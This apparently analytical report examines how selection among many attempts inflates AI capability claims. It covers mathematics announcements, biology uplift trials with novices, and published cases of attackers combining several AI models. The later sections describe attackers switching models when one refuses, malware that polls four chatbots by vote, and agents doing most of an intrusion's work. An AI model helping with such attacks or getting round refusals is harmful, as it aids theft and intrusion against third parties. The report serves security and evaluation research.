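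For a subscriber, the 44.4% is a single-try rate, because they ask once and get one answer. They don't need to know how many candidates the system rejected. Such a score is more useful than a pass@k figure from the same model, because the product has to choose an answer without knowing which one is correct.

The same design makes "pass@1" ambiguous. Suppose a product makes ten attempts at each task and has a perfect checker, and the model inside it succeeds on 20% of attempts. The product will then succeed on 89% of tasks in one try. If an evaluator gives it two tries, it will succeed on 99%, but the model will have made 20 attempts. Comparing this product with a rival's plain model is fair if readers are choosing what to buy and can see both prices, but not if they want to compare the models themselves. A safety test of the plain model could also miss what a subscriber to the multi-agent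 version can do.

### From ten results to 722 manuscripts

Showcase results differ from benchmark scores because a company can choose which problems to talk about after seeing which ones the model solved. In 2026, OpenAI published a series of mathematical showcases that varied widely in how much they disclosed about the failures.

In February, OpenAI released attempts at all ten First Proof problems, at least five of them probably correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes several kinds of selection behind that count. OpenAI ran versions of a model that was still in training, which solved two problems at first and at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, and for some problems OpenAI chose "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Five out of ten is therefore an expert-checked total across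 model versions and attempts, not the success rate of any single version on one attempt.

Later announcements didn't say how many problems the models had tried. OpenAI's proof about unit distances, which settled a question Erdős had posed 80 years earlier, came from testing a model on "a collection of Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI didn't give the size of the collection in that description. After the ten results of August, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumor on Mastodon that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%. The rumor may be wrong, but readers had no better figure, and the announcement was consistent with any rate from 2% to 100%.

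OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September also came from a wider search. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account that it set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and "a few other high-impact problems". Six of the seven prize problems were open, so Navier–Stokes was one of at least six targets. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the same internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems.

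The advisory group, AGMAI, then asked mathematicians how laboratories should release such results, and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. For each result, the laboratory should publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The group also asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers can't use.

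On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the company declined to stop using closed models. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

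The 372 successes out of 4,000 give a rate of about 9%, but not all of them are solutions, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that OpenAI described 63% of the problems in the release as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. They also found complete Lean certificates for 42%.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
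|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

Corrections have a much smaller effect. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Even if each withdrawal removed a whole problem from the list, the figure in the top row would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%.

These rates don't affect whether a proof is correct. The most celebrated paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof has a Lean certificate, and the theorem would be equally true if the model had failed on the other 3,999 problems. Mathematicians can ignore those failures when building on the theorem, but to judge whether the model would solve a problem of their own, they need the 6% or 9% rate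 and must know how similar their problem is to the ones OpenAI chose.

The zeta result, which attracted the most attention, is also unrepresentative of how the others were produced. OpenAI said that it did not come from the standard procedure, so the description "one prompt, one agent" does not apply to it. Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more computation than the others.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts took as long on average, the total was about 32 hours per result and about 51 per full solution. At the same rough prices, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000. The published average covers only the successes, so the failed attempts may have cost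 less or more.

The next day, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that "We know nothing about the failure rate." That goes too far, because the number of attempted problems gives an overall failure rate of about 91%. But the complaint is fair if it concerns the procedure. OpenAI released prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results, and Marcus asks whether the model wrote each proof in a single attempt or repeatedly checked it with Lean and revised it. If the model could keep revising until Lean accepted the proof, one prompt could contain hundreds of attempts.

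A record of each attempt would also help explain why the success rate was higher on problems considered important. The successes include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. The success rate on those 500 was 18% if OpenAI tried them all, and higher if it tried fewer, compared with at most about 8% on the remaining problems. Famous problems may suit the model better because mathematicians have written more about them, or OpenAI may have tried harder on them. The difference matters to someone with an obscure problem, but the published totals don't show how much each explanation contributed.

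### A fixed list of Erdős problems

Epoch AI built FrontierMath Erdős to show which problems were tried, with which models and at what cost, since company announcements leave these details out. According to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains the online catalog of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 still unsolved that Bloom considered significant and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models tested solved none.

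Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, usually with larger budgets and sometimes with a different agent set-up. Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The costs suggest that retrying did not cause the rise from two solved problems to five. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so those attempts would have failed under the benchmark's limit. Astra succeeded on every attempt at the two problems it could solve within the limit. At $300, spending more per attempt therefore probably helps more than making extra attempts, although a handful of problems is weak evidence. All 172 attempts at the other 63 problems failed.

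The extra attempts also show how misleading it can be to count only the cost of successful attempts. The cheapest solution to each of the five problems comes to about $1,600 in total, so a company could truthfully announce that its model had settled five open Erdős problems with $1,600 of computation. But Epoch AI spent more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The $2,000 that OpenAI gave for its ten August results is a figure like the $1,600.

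Selection affects even a fixed list, and here it lowers the models' scores. Bloom chose from problems that were still open in August 2026, after many people had already tried them with AI. By Bloom's rough estimate, AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by then, and none of them could be on the list. Including them along with Astra's two would give a rate of 7% to 10%, though the earlier solutions came from various systems with unknown numbers of tries. The Lean requirement also lowers scores, because a model could find a proof and still fail the benchmark if it couldn't formalize it. The unit-distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

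OpenAI's models therefore have very different success rates on "open problems", depending on who chose the problems and what the model had to produce.

| Problems | Model and conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected open problems, September 2026 | OpenAI's internal model, highest result | nearly 48% |
| The same problems | GPT-6 Astra, highest result | about 16% |
| About 4,000 open problems, October 2026 | The internal model, mostly one prompt each | 9%, or 6% for full solutions |
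| 68 Erdős problems | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt, $300, Lean proof required | 3% |

The top two rows come from a chart that OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes proof, as described in Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), a Chinese news report. Leech and colleagues give the earlier rate as 45% and point out that the rate in October, a month later, was lower. The rates differ because the chart used a selected set of problems and quoted the highest result, while the October figure covers a much larger collection with mostly one prompt per problem. A reader who saw only the chart would expect the model to solve about half of the open problems it tried, while one who saw only FrontierMath Erdős would expect it to solve almost none.

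Showcase claims can also have faults that reporting the number of failed attempts would not reveal. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved Erdős problems. They withdrew the claim after it emerged that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions.

### What users choose to keep and share

Users and editors also select outputs, and were doing so long before current models. In September 2020, the Guardian published an essay by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" In a note below the essay, the editors explained that GPT-3 had written eight essays and that they had combined the best parts of each, cutting lines and paragraphs and changing the order in places. They added that they could have run one of the eight in full, and that the editing had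 taken less time than editing many human writers' work.

Picking passages from eight essays is a stronger form of selection than picking one of the eight. If each essay has five sections, and each section independently has a 30% chance of being good, the chance that at least one essay is good throughout is about 2%. The chance that the editors can find a good version of every section across the eight essays is about 74%. Real sections have to fit together, so the true gain is smaller. The Guardian was open about its method, but readers could not judge how much the editing had helped without seeing the eight originals.

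In early 2024 OpenAI promoted its video generator Sora with "Air Head", a short film about a man with a yellow balloon for a head, made by the Toronto group shy kids. Patrick Cederberg, one of the makers, later told the trade publication fxguide that they had generated roughly 300 times as much footage as they used. For a film of about 80 seconds, that would be between six and seven hours. The team also corrected shots by hand, for instance where the balloon was the wrong color.

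Filmmakers throw away good shots, whether generated or filmed with an ordinary camera, so the ratio of 300 to 1 doesn't mean that only one clip in 300 was usable. "Air Head" was a fair demonstration of what a skilled team could make with Sora in a few weeks. But it was misleading to someone who expected to type a sentence and receive a finished film, and nothing in the film showed that making it had taken more than that.

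Chatbots have long had a button for generating another answer, and anyone can put the same question to two or three services, but there is little public data on how often ordinary users do either or how they choose among the answers. More tries give them a better chance of getting a good answer too, but they have to recognize it themselves. This works for a birthday poem, where keeping the best of several versions is a real improvement because the only test is whether the user likes it. But a user who regenerates a medical answer until it sounds right may be selecting for agreement with what they already believed.

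Sharing adds another round of selection, which can make a model look better or worse than it is. If a model gives an absurd answer to 1% of questions and a thousand people each ask one, the chance that at least one of them gets an absurd answer is above 99.99%, and that answer is probably the one that spreads. In May 2024, soon after Google added AI-written summaries to its search results, screenshots circulated of summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Google replied that some of the screenshots were fake and that many of the real errors came from unusual searches. The glue and rock answers were real and were good evidence that the system could fail badly, but they were almost no use for estimating how often it did.

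A collection of failures, like a collection of successes, doesn't show how many attempts were made. People also keep sharing failures after the model that produced them has been replaced, because screenshots seldom show the version or settings. Someone who mostly sees shared mistakes may underestimate current systems as much as someone who mostly sees launch videos overestimates them.

### Does selection change what people believe?

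No published experiment or survey seems to have tested whether disclosing the number of attempts changes people's opinion of a model, so the effect of best-of-many reporting on public belief is inferred. An easy test would be to tell one group that a model had made progress on 372 open problems and another that it had made progress on 372 of about 4,000, then ask both groups how likely the model is to succeed on the next one.

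The inference has some support from experiments on other subjects. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked people to estimate an average when they could see only a selected part of the data. A substantial fraction averaged the numbers they could see, and for many, the missing numbers didn't come to mind. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin studied a game in which one player could report a number or withhold it. Those players tended to withhold low numbers, and the other players were not suspicious enough when no number was reported. If people read launch charts in the same way, they will treat a reported success as typical and won't be suspicious enough when the number of tries is missing.

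But the effect could be weaker for AI announcements than in laboratory games, because readers know that companies advertise and many can try the product within minutes. Their own experience may then influence them more than any chart, at least for everyday tasks. It can't correct their impression of an unreleased model, such as the one behind the 722 manuscripts, or of tasks they can't judge.

Disclosing how many problems a model failed on might not shift beliefs in the expected direction. Learning that it failed on more than 3,600 problems could make it seem less capable, or readers could be more impressed that a machine was able to attempt 4,000 research problems at all. Informed readers of the October release disagreed. Leech and colleagues, who knew how many problems had been attempted, called the result "insanely impressive", while Marcus concluded that "we can tell almost nothing" from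 the initial report.

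## Trials that gave novices several models at once

A launch score measures what a model can produce, but the danger from a harmful capability depends on what a person can do with the model's help. In two studies published in 2026, researchers gave people with little biology training several leading models at once and let them switch freely between models. People with models did much better on computer-based problems than people who had only the internet. Models made no clear difference to how many people finished the work in a physical laboratory. Both studies used models from mid-2025, and current ones may help more.

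### Problems on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. All participants could search the web. Those given models could also use Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others through a single tool, as well as a Google system that searches the web and writes reports. The researchers wanted to imitate a malicious user who can check one model's answer against another's.

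The study had two cohorts. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through questions from six of the sets over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and knew Python. Most of them did one long coding task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

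Overall, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high for participants with models as for those without, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. If accuracy without models was 5%, the interval corresponds to 12% to 27% with them. The percentages are low partly because the marking was strict. In three of the sets, a fully correct answer had to include every true statement on a list and no false ones.

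With models, the novices scored higher than experts on two tests of practical knowledge about viruses and other pathogens, 28% to 22% and 41% to 31%. The experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, 33% to 25%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the scores partly reflect the difference in time.

The coding tasks gave mixed results. On one, the average score was 78% with models and 17% without. On another, nobody in either group scored any points. On the longest task, which could take 13 hours, the average was 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models didn't help here because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the internet-only group didn't have to find it. That is plausible, but they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and only about 15 people did each coding task.

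The study's main weakness is its small sample, since the results on six of the eight sets come from the same ten people. Not all participants were typical novices, as some had experience testing models or writing prompts, and one mentioned past laboratory work. The available models also changed when Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through, although only 11% of participants used it and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Participants knew whether they had models, which may have affected how hard they tried. The interval around 4.16 doesn't account for these problems. Still, people with models did better on seven of the eight sets, and it would take a large bias to produce a difference of this size.

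### Models alone and people using them

Models working alone often scored higher than people who were using models. The table shows four of the question sets.

| Question set | People with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
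| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best), 10.7% (average) |

The comparison with the best model is a best-of-many result, because Zhang and colleagues used the answers to identify that model, while participants had to guess which model to trust. The gap on the pathogen test disappears when participants are compared with the average model, so they did about as well as if they had each picked a model at random and copied its answer. On the molecular biology test, however, the best model scored 24 points higher than the participants. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, so many participants probably had access to a better answer and didn't submit it.

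Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark on which people clearly outscored the models, but the evidence is weak. The study used only 18 of its questions, so 5 correct answers would give the reported 27.8%. Some participants had also found questions from the benchmark posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The participants' notes give some idea of how they chose between models. About half expressed doubt about which model's answer to trust, and 83.1% described checking a model's output. (These shares can't be out of 57 separate people, because no group of 57 or fewer could give 83.1%. They fit a total of 77, so the researchers may have counted some people once for each set of problems.) One participant saw Claude and Gemini contradict each other and turned to other sources. Another reported not feeling stuck because the models mostly gave similar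 answers. Such agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are right, since models often make the same mistakes.

Participants also judged their own final answers poorly. When they said they were 100% confident, people with models scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for people without models. Users with several candidate answers have to choose among them, so judgment this unreliable limits how much the extra candidates can help. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which makes sense when the model knows more than the user. But someone who defers still has to decide which model to follow when two disagree.

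Having several models can also help when some of them refuse, because the user can switch to one that answers. The researchers ran four models by themselves on the longest task, and two refused most or all of the requests. Each refusal counted as zero, so the average understates what the other two could do. In the notes from people with models, 90% gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that most participants reported little difficulty, but people may not have mentioned a refusal that they got around by switching.

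### Eight weeks in a laboratory

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, recounts that by early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use such knowledge to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 novices, run by the research group Active Site. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, and the people who judged the results didn't know which participants had used models.

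The trial gave 77 people access to models and the internet, and 76 people access to the internet only. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. The tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in the tasks. The group with models could use any from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including several at once. These models ran without the usual safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests).

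As a group, the 77 people given models used all three companies' models heavily. OpenAI's produced 42% of the generated text, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
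| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The last row has a wide interval because it is based on only nine successes. If three more participants with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.38 instead of 0.79. The precision of such a ratio depends mainly on the number of successes, not the number of participants. With the same completion rates, narrowing the interval to a factor of 1.5 in either direction would take about 1,500 participants.

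Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned for 19% finishing without models and 40% with them, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Only 6.6% actually finished without models. At that rate, doubling the odds would have raised completion to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that increase. Even if models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

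The researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI models helped at all at 86%. The pooled estimate is a better guide than the nine completions, but it generalizes from only five tasks, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

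The group with models also made more partial progress, with a larger share getting through at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. These 21 results aren't independent, because a person who reaches a late stage also counts at the earlier ones. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But this was the only significant difference among the four individual tasks that the researchers had chosen as secondary outcomes. If models had no effect and the four results were independent, there would still be a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

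Whether these results are reassuring depends on how large an effect would be worrying. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect a safety study might need to detect. They argue that a claim of safety needs evidence that the effect is below a limit set in advance, not just the lack of a significant difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people.

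If models had made novices five times as likely to complete the core workflow, there would have been about 25 completions with models, and there were 4. This is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give novices a fivefold advantage under these conditions, but a doubling remains possible. Compared with people attempting real misuse, participants were at a disadvantage because they couldn't study outside the sessions and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. They also had advantages, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and presented the work as separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

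### Poor advice or unskilled hands

The studies may differ because writing an answer is easier than doing the work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The laboratory participants' views support this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them increasingly believed that models would have helped.

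The rules allowed unlimited attempts in the laboratory, but an attempt could take days, whereas someone answering a written question can get another answer from a model in minutes. The main outcome also required success on three different tasks, so a model that helped with growing cells couldn't raise the completion rate much if most people failed to assemble the DNA.

A more recent analysis of the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks shows that poor manual skill was only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) concentrated on a planning step in the DNA task that participants could do entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials from a list. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who ordered any materials had ordered the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed,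 which seemed to show that most people failed at the manual work.

But many of the 56 had ordered several options, with the right ones among them. The original count was similar to pass@k, because it gave credit if the right choice appeared anywhere in the order. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which materials each person used in their last attempt and found that only 33 had used the right ones. Four of those had chosen an unsuitable method, which left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. More than half of the 60 had therefore made a planning mistake that would have ruined the attempt regardless of their manual skill.

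The 41% may overestimate how the others would have done with a correct plan, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. But the transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice on a problem they should have been able to solve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. This is reasonable, but better advice doesn't by itself show that results will improve, because people would still have to recognize the advice as good and carry it out.

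Every participant with models could have asked a second company's model for its opinion, but the planning mistakes still happened. Either the models tended to make the same mistakes, or people asked only one model, or they saw a correct answer and didn't recognize it. If the models all made the same mistake, adding another similar model wouldn't have helped, but if people overlooked correct answers, a better way of checking answers might have.

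### The missing comparison

Neither study had a group with access to only one model. The 4.16 and the 1.4 therefore combine the effect of having any model with the effect of having several to choose from. The second effect could be large, zero or negative. Extra models could hurt if they lead people to abandon a correct answer for a more persuasive wrong one.

Usage records can't show whether using several models helped. People may turn to a second model because they are stuck, in which case those who used several would look worse even if switching helped them. Or the most capable participants may be the ones who think to compare models. In the laboratory trial, people who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this doesn't show what would have happened if they had used them less.

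Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions for any uplift study: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. To measure the benefit of choice, researchers would need to split the last condition and randomly assign people to one model or several. They could test these groups on the same problems:

| Group | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Internet only | The starting point |
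| One model | The benefit of having a model at all |
| One model in several separate chats | The benefit of getting more answers from the same model |
| Several models | The added benefit of having different models |

Several models also provide more answers, so without the third group, a benefit from extra tries could look like a benefit from variety. All the groups with models would need the same time and the same total number of messages. If researchers choose each person's single model at random, they will measure the benefit of choice over an average model. An adversary with only one model would probably pick a good one, so a comparison with the best model is more relevant to safety. Researchers would have to identify that model beforehand on other problems, or luck would influence the choice.

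The AI-alone condition could use the same four models and the same number of answers. The researchers could then compare the share of problems that at least one model solved with the share that participants answered correctly. They should also record every answer each participant saw. If participants often saw the right answer but submitted a different one, the problem was selecting among answers. If they seldom saw it, either the models lacked the knowledge or the participants asked the wrong questions.

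Such a study would need to be large, because adding a second good model probably helps much less than having one at all. Suppose people answer 50% of questions correctly with one model and 55% with several. By the standard Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, researchers would need about 1,700 independent answers in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting this difference. That is feasible in a computer-based study, where one person can answer dozens of questions, although answers from the same person aren't fully independent. In a laboratory study, detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 10% would take about 1,100 people per group, each working for eight weeks.

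## Reports of attackers using several models

Some real attackers already move between models from different companies, as the two biology trials allowed. AI companies and security firms have described such cases since late 2025, mainly in hacking and online propaganda. Some attackers give different stages of the work to different models, some switch models when one refuses or is unavailable, and others compare several models' answers to the same question. Only the last of these involves choosing among candidates, as best-of-n and majority voting do.

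Seven published cases have enough detail to sort, and two of them fit more than one pattern.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dividing the work | A Russian influence operation; a Chinese-language phishing project; an intrusion into Mexican government networks |
| Replacing a model | The Mexican intrusion; an attacker whose logs Cisco Talos found; a hacker in Zhuhai, China; the CLOSEDQUORUM malware |
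| Comparing answers | A hacking campaign against European political parties; CLOSEDQUORUM |

### Dividing the work

The first two cases come from a report that OpenAI published in October 2025. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* summarizes the report's main finding, that the attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plans. A Russia-based actor had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed to be for a separate video model. The users of a cluster of Chinese-language accounts refined a system for phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or other data) with ChatGPT and wanted to run it on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

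OpenAI could observe only how each project used ChatGPT and had to infer the rest. Ben Nimmo, who investigates misuse at OpenAI, told reporters that investigators get "just a glimpse" of how such actors use any one model. The Russian operation clearly divided the work by what each model did well, because making a video takes a video model. The phishing group may have chosen DeepSeek for its price, its availability in China or its looser safeguards, rather than for better performance on the task. The campaigns didn't seem very effective, and OpenAI mostly saw attackers use ChatGPT to improve their existing tactics.

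The Mexican intrusion did more damage. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports findings from Gambit Security, an Israeli startup. Over about a month starting in December 2025, an unknown attacker stole up to 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million taxpayer records. The targets included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and several state governments. The attacker used Claude first, then ChatGPT when they had problems with Claude or needed more information.

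That description fits both dividing work between models and replacing one with another. The "problems" could have been refusals, outages or poor answers. If Claude gave poor answers, ChatGPT added ability, but if Claude refused, ChatGPT may only have done what Claude was already able to do.

### Replacing a model

A replacement model can help an attacker even if it can't do anything the first model couldn't. Suppose two models can do the same 70% of the tasks in a plan, and each independently refuses half of the requests. One model alone would complete 35% of the tasks, and the two together would complete 52.5%. A test of ability alone would show no benefit from the second model.

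The most direct example of an attacker replacing one model with another comes from Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs of attackers' conversations with AI tools. In one log, the attacker abandoned a censored model for an uncensored version, which completed the task. But most attackers in the logs got the models they were already using to comply, so they had little reason to switch.

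Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models. That is partly because the logs came from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so an attacker who used only an open-weight model on a private machine would be less likely to appear in them.

A list of the models an attacker set up can mislead, because the attacker may have barely used some of them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the hacker in Zhuhai had set up DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, as well as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The hacker used DeepSeek for most of the recorded work. The Claude Code history contained little more than connection tests, and the Qwen tool had only two sessions. Codex may have contributed more, but its chat logs did not survive.

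Unit 42 thinks the hacker tried several models and settled on the most permissive one. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This supports Unit 42's explanation, although the hacker could also have chosen DeepSeek for its price or convenience. The hacker was selecting one model before the attack, which can find a better tool but doesn't provide a second opinion at each step.

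DeepSeek, the chosen model, did not fully compromise any target in its autonomous attacks. Unit 42 confirmed data thefts from three organizations, but these came from attacks that the hacker ran manually.

### Comparing answers

CLOSEDQUORUM, Windows malware built to steal login details and cryptocurrency, is the clearest design for comparing models' answers. Fetterman (2026) presented it in *The Closed Quorum* for Cisco Talos in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before each action and has no built-in way for a person to give it commands once it is running. Paganini (2026), in *CLOSEDQUORUM, the malware that asks four AI models what to do next*, describes the process as a vote.

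A vote like this may add little. Suppose each of four models picks the better of two actions 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and the program breaks ties at random. The vote is then right 78% of the time. Three models would do equally well, because the fourth only creates ties. If the models always made the same mistakes, the vote would be right 70% of the time, like a single model. Real models' errors partly overlap, so their result falls in between. The four services may be more useful as backups for one another, because CLOSEDQUORUM can keep running if one is unavailable.

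Talos could not determine who made the malware or whether anyone had used it against real targets. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) also says that nobody has confirmed its use. CLOSEDQUORUM therefore shows that someone built a voting system for malware, but not that the system works. Public records still contain few examples of malware that queries any AI model. Fetterman first found about nine named families, some of them research demonstrations, and Talos's new tracking tool then found about 20 more examples.

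Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the only case of comparing different models' findings in a confirmed attack. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The attacker's software managed a set of AI agents that, among other tasks, vetted findings from different AI models. Anthropic mentions the vetting only in passing and doesn't name the other models, so it is unclear how many of the 14 break-ins depended on it.

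Attackers may rarely compare models because they can often check answers more reliably by testing them. Another attacker in Anthropic's report had software that retested each finding to see whether it gave access. Such a test can reject a wrong answer even if every model agrees on it, and it works equally well on repeated attempts by a single model. Comparing models is more useful where testing is slow or risky, for example where a failed attempt could alert the victim.

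### More agents and bigger budgets

Other cases involve more than one model but are harder to classify. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) describes one person who used agents from two developers. Security Boulevard mentions a Russian-speaking attacker who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network devices in over 55 countries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that used DeepSeek and another commercial model. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) identifies DeepSeek as the main model but does not name the second. The group targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days, but these figures are not enough to determine what the second model added.

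The latest reports from AI companies emphasize the number and independence of agents more than the variety of models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 16, 2026), which covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools, describes attackers moving from basic prompting to autonomous systems with many agents. Earlier in the year, the group had not yet seen state-backed hackers or influence operations achieve capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat.

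The agents in a multi-agent attack can all be copies of one model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, describes a campaign in which groups of Claude Code instances carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese-speaking group that had one lead agent assign tasks to many others working in parallel. These attackers got many tries and did a lot of work in parallel without needing a second company's model.

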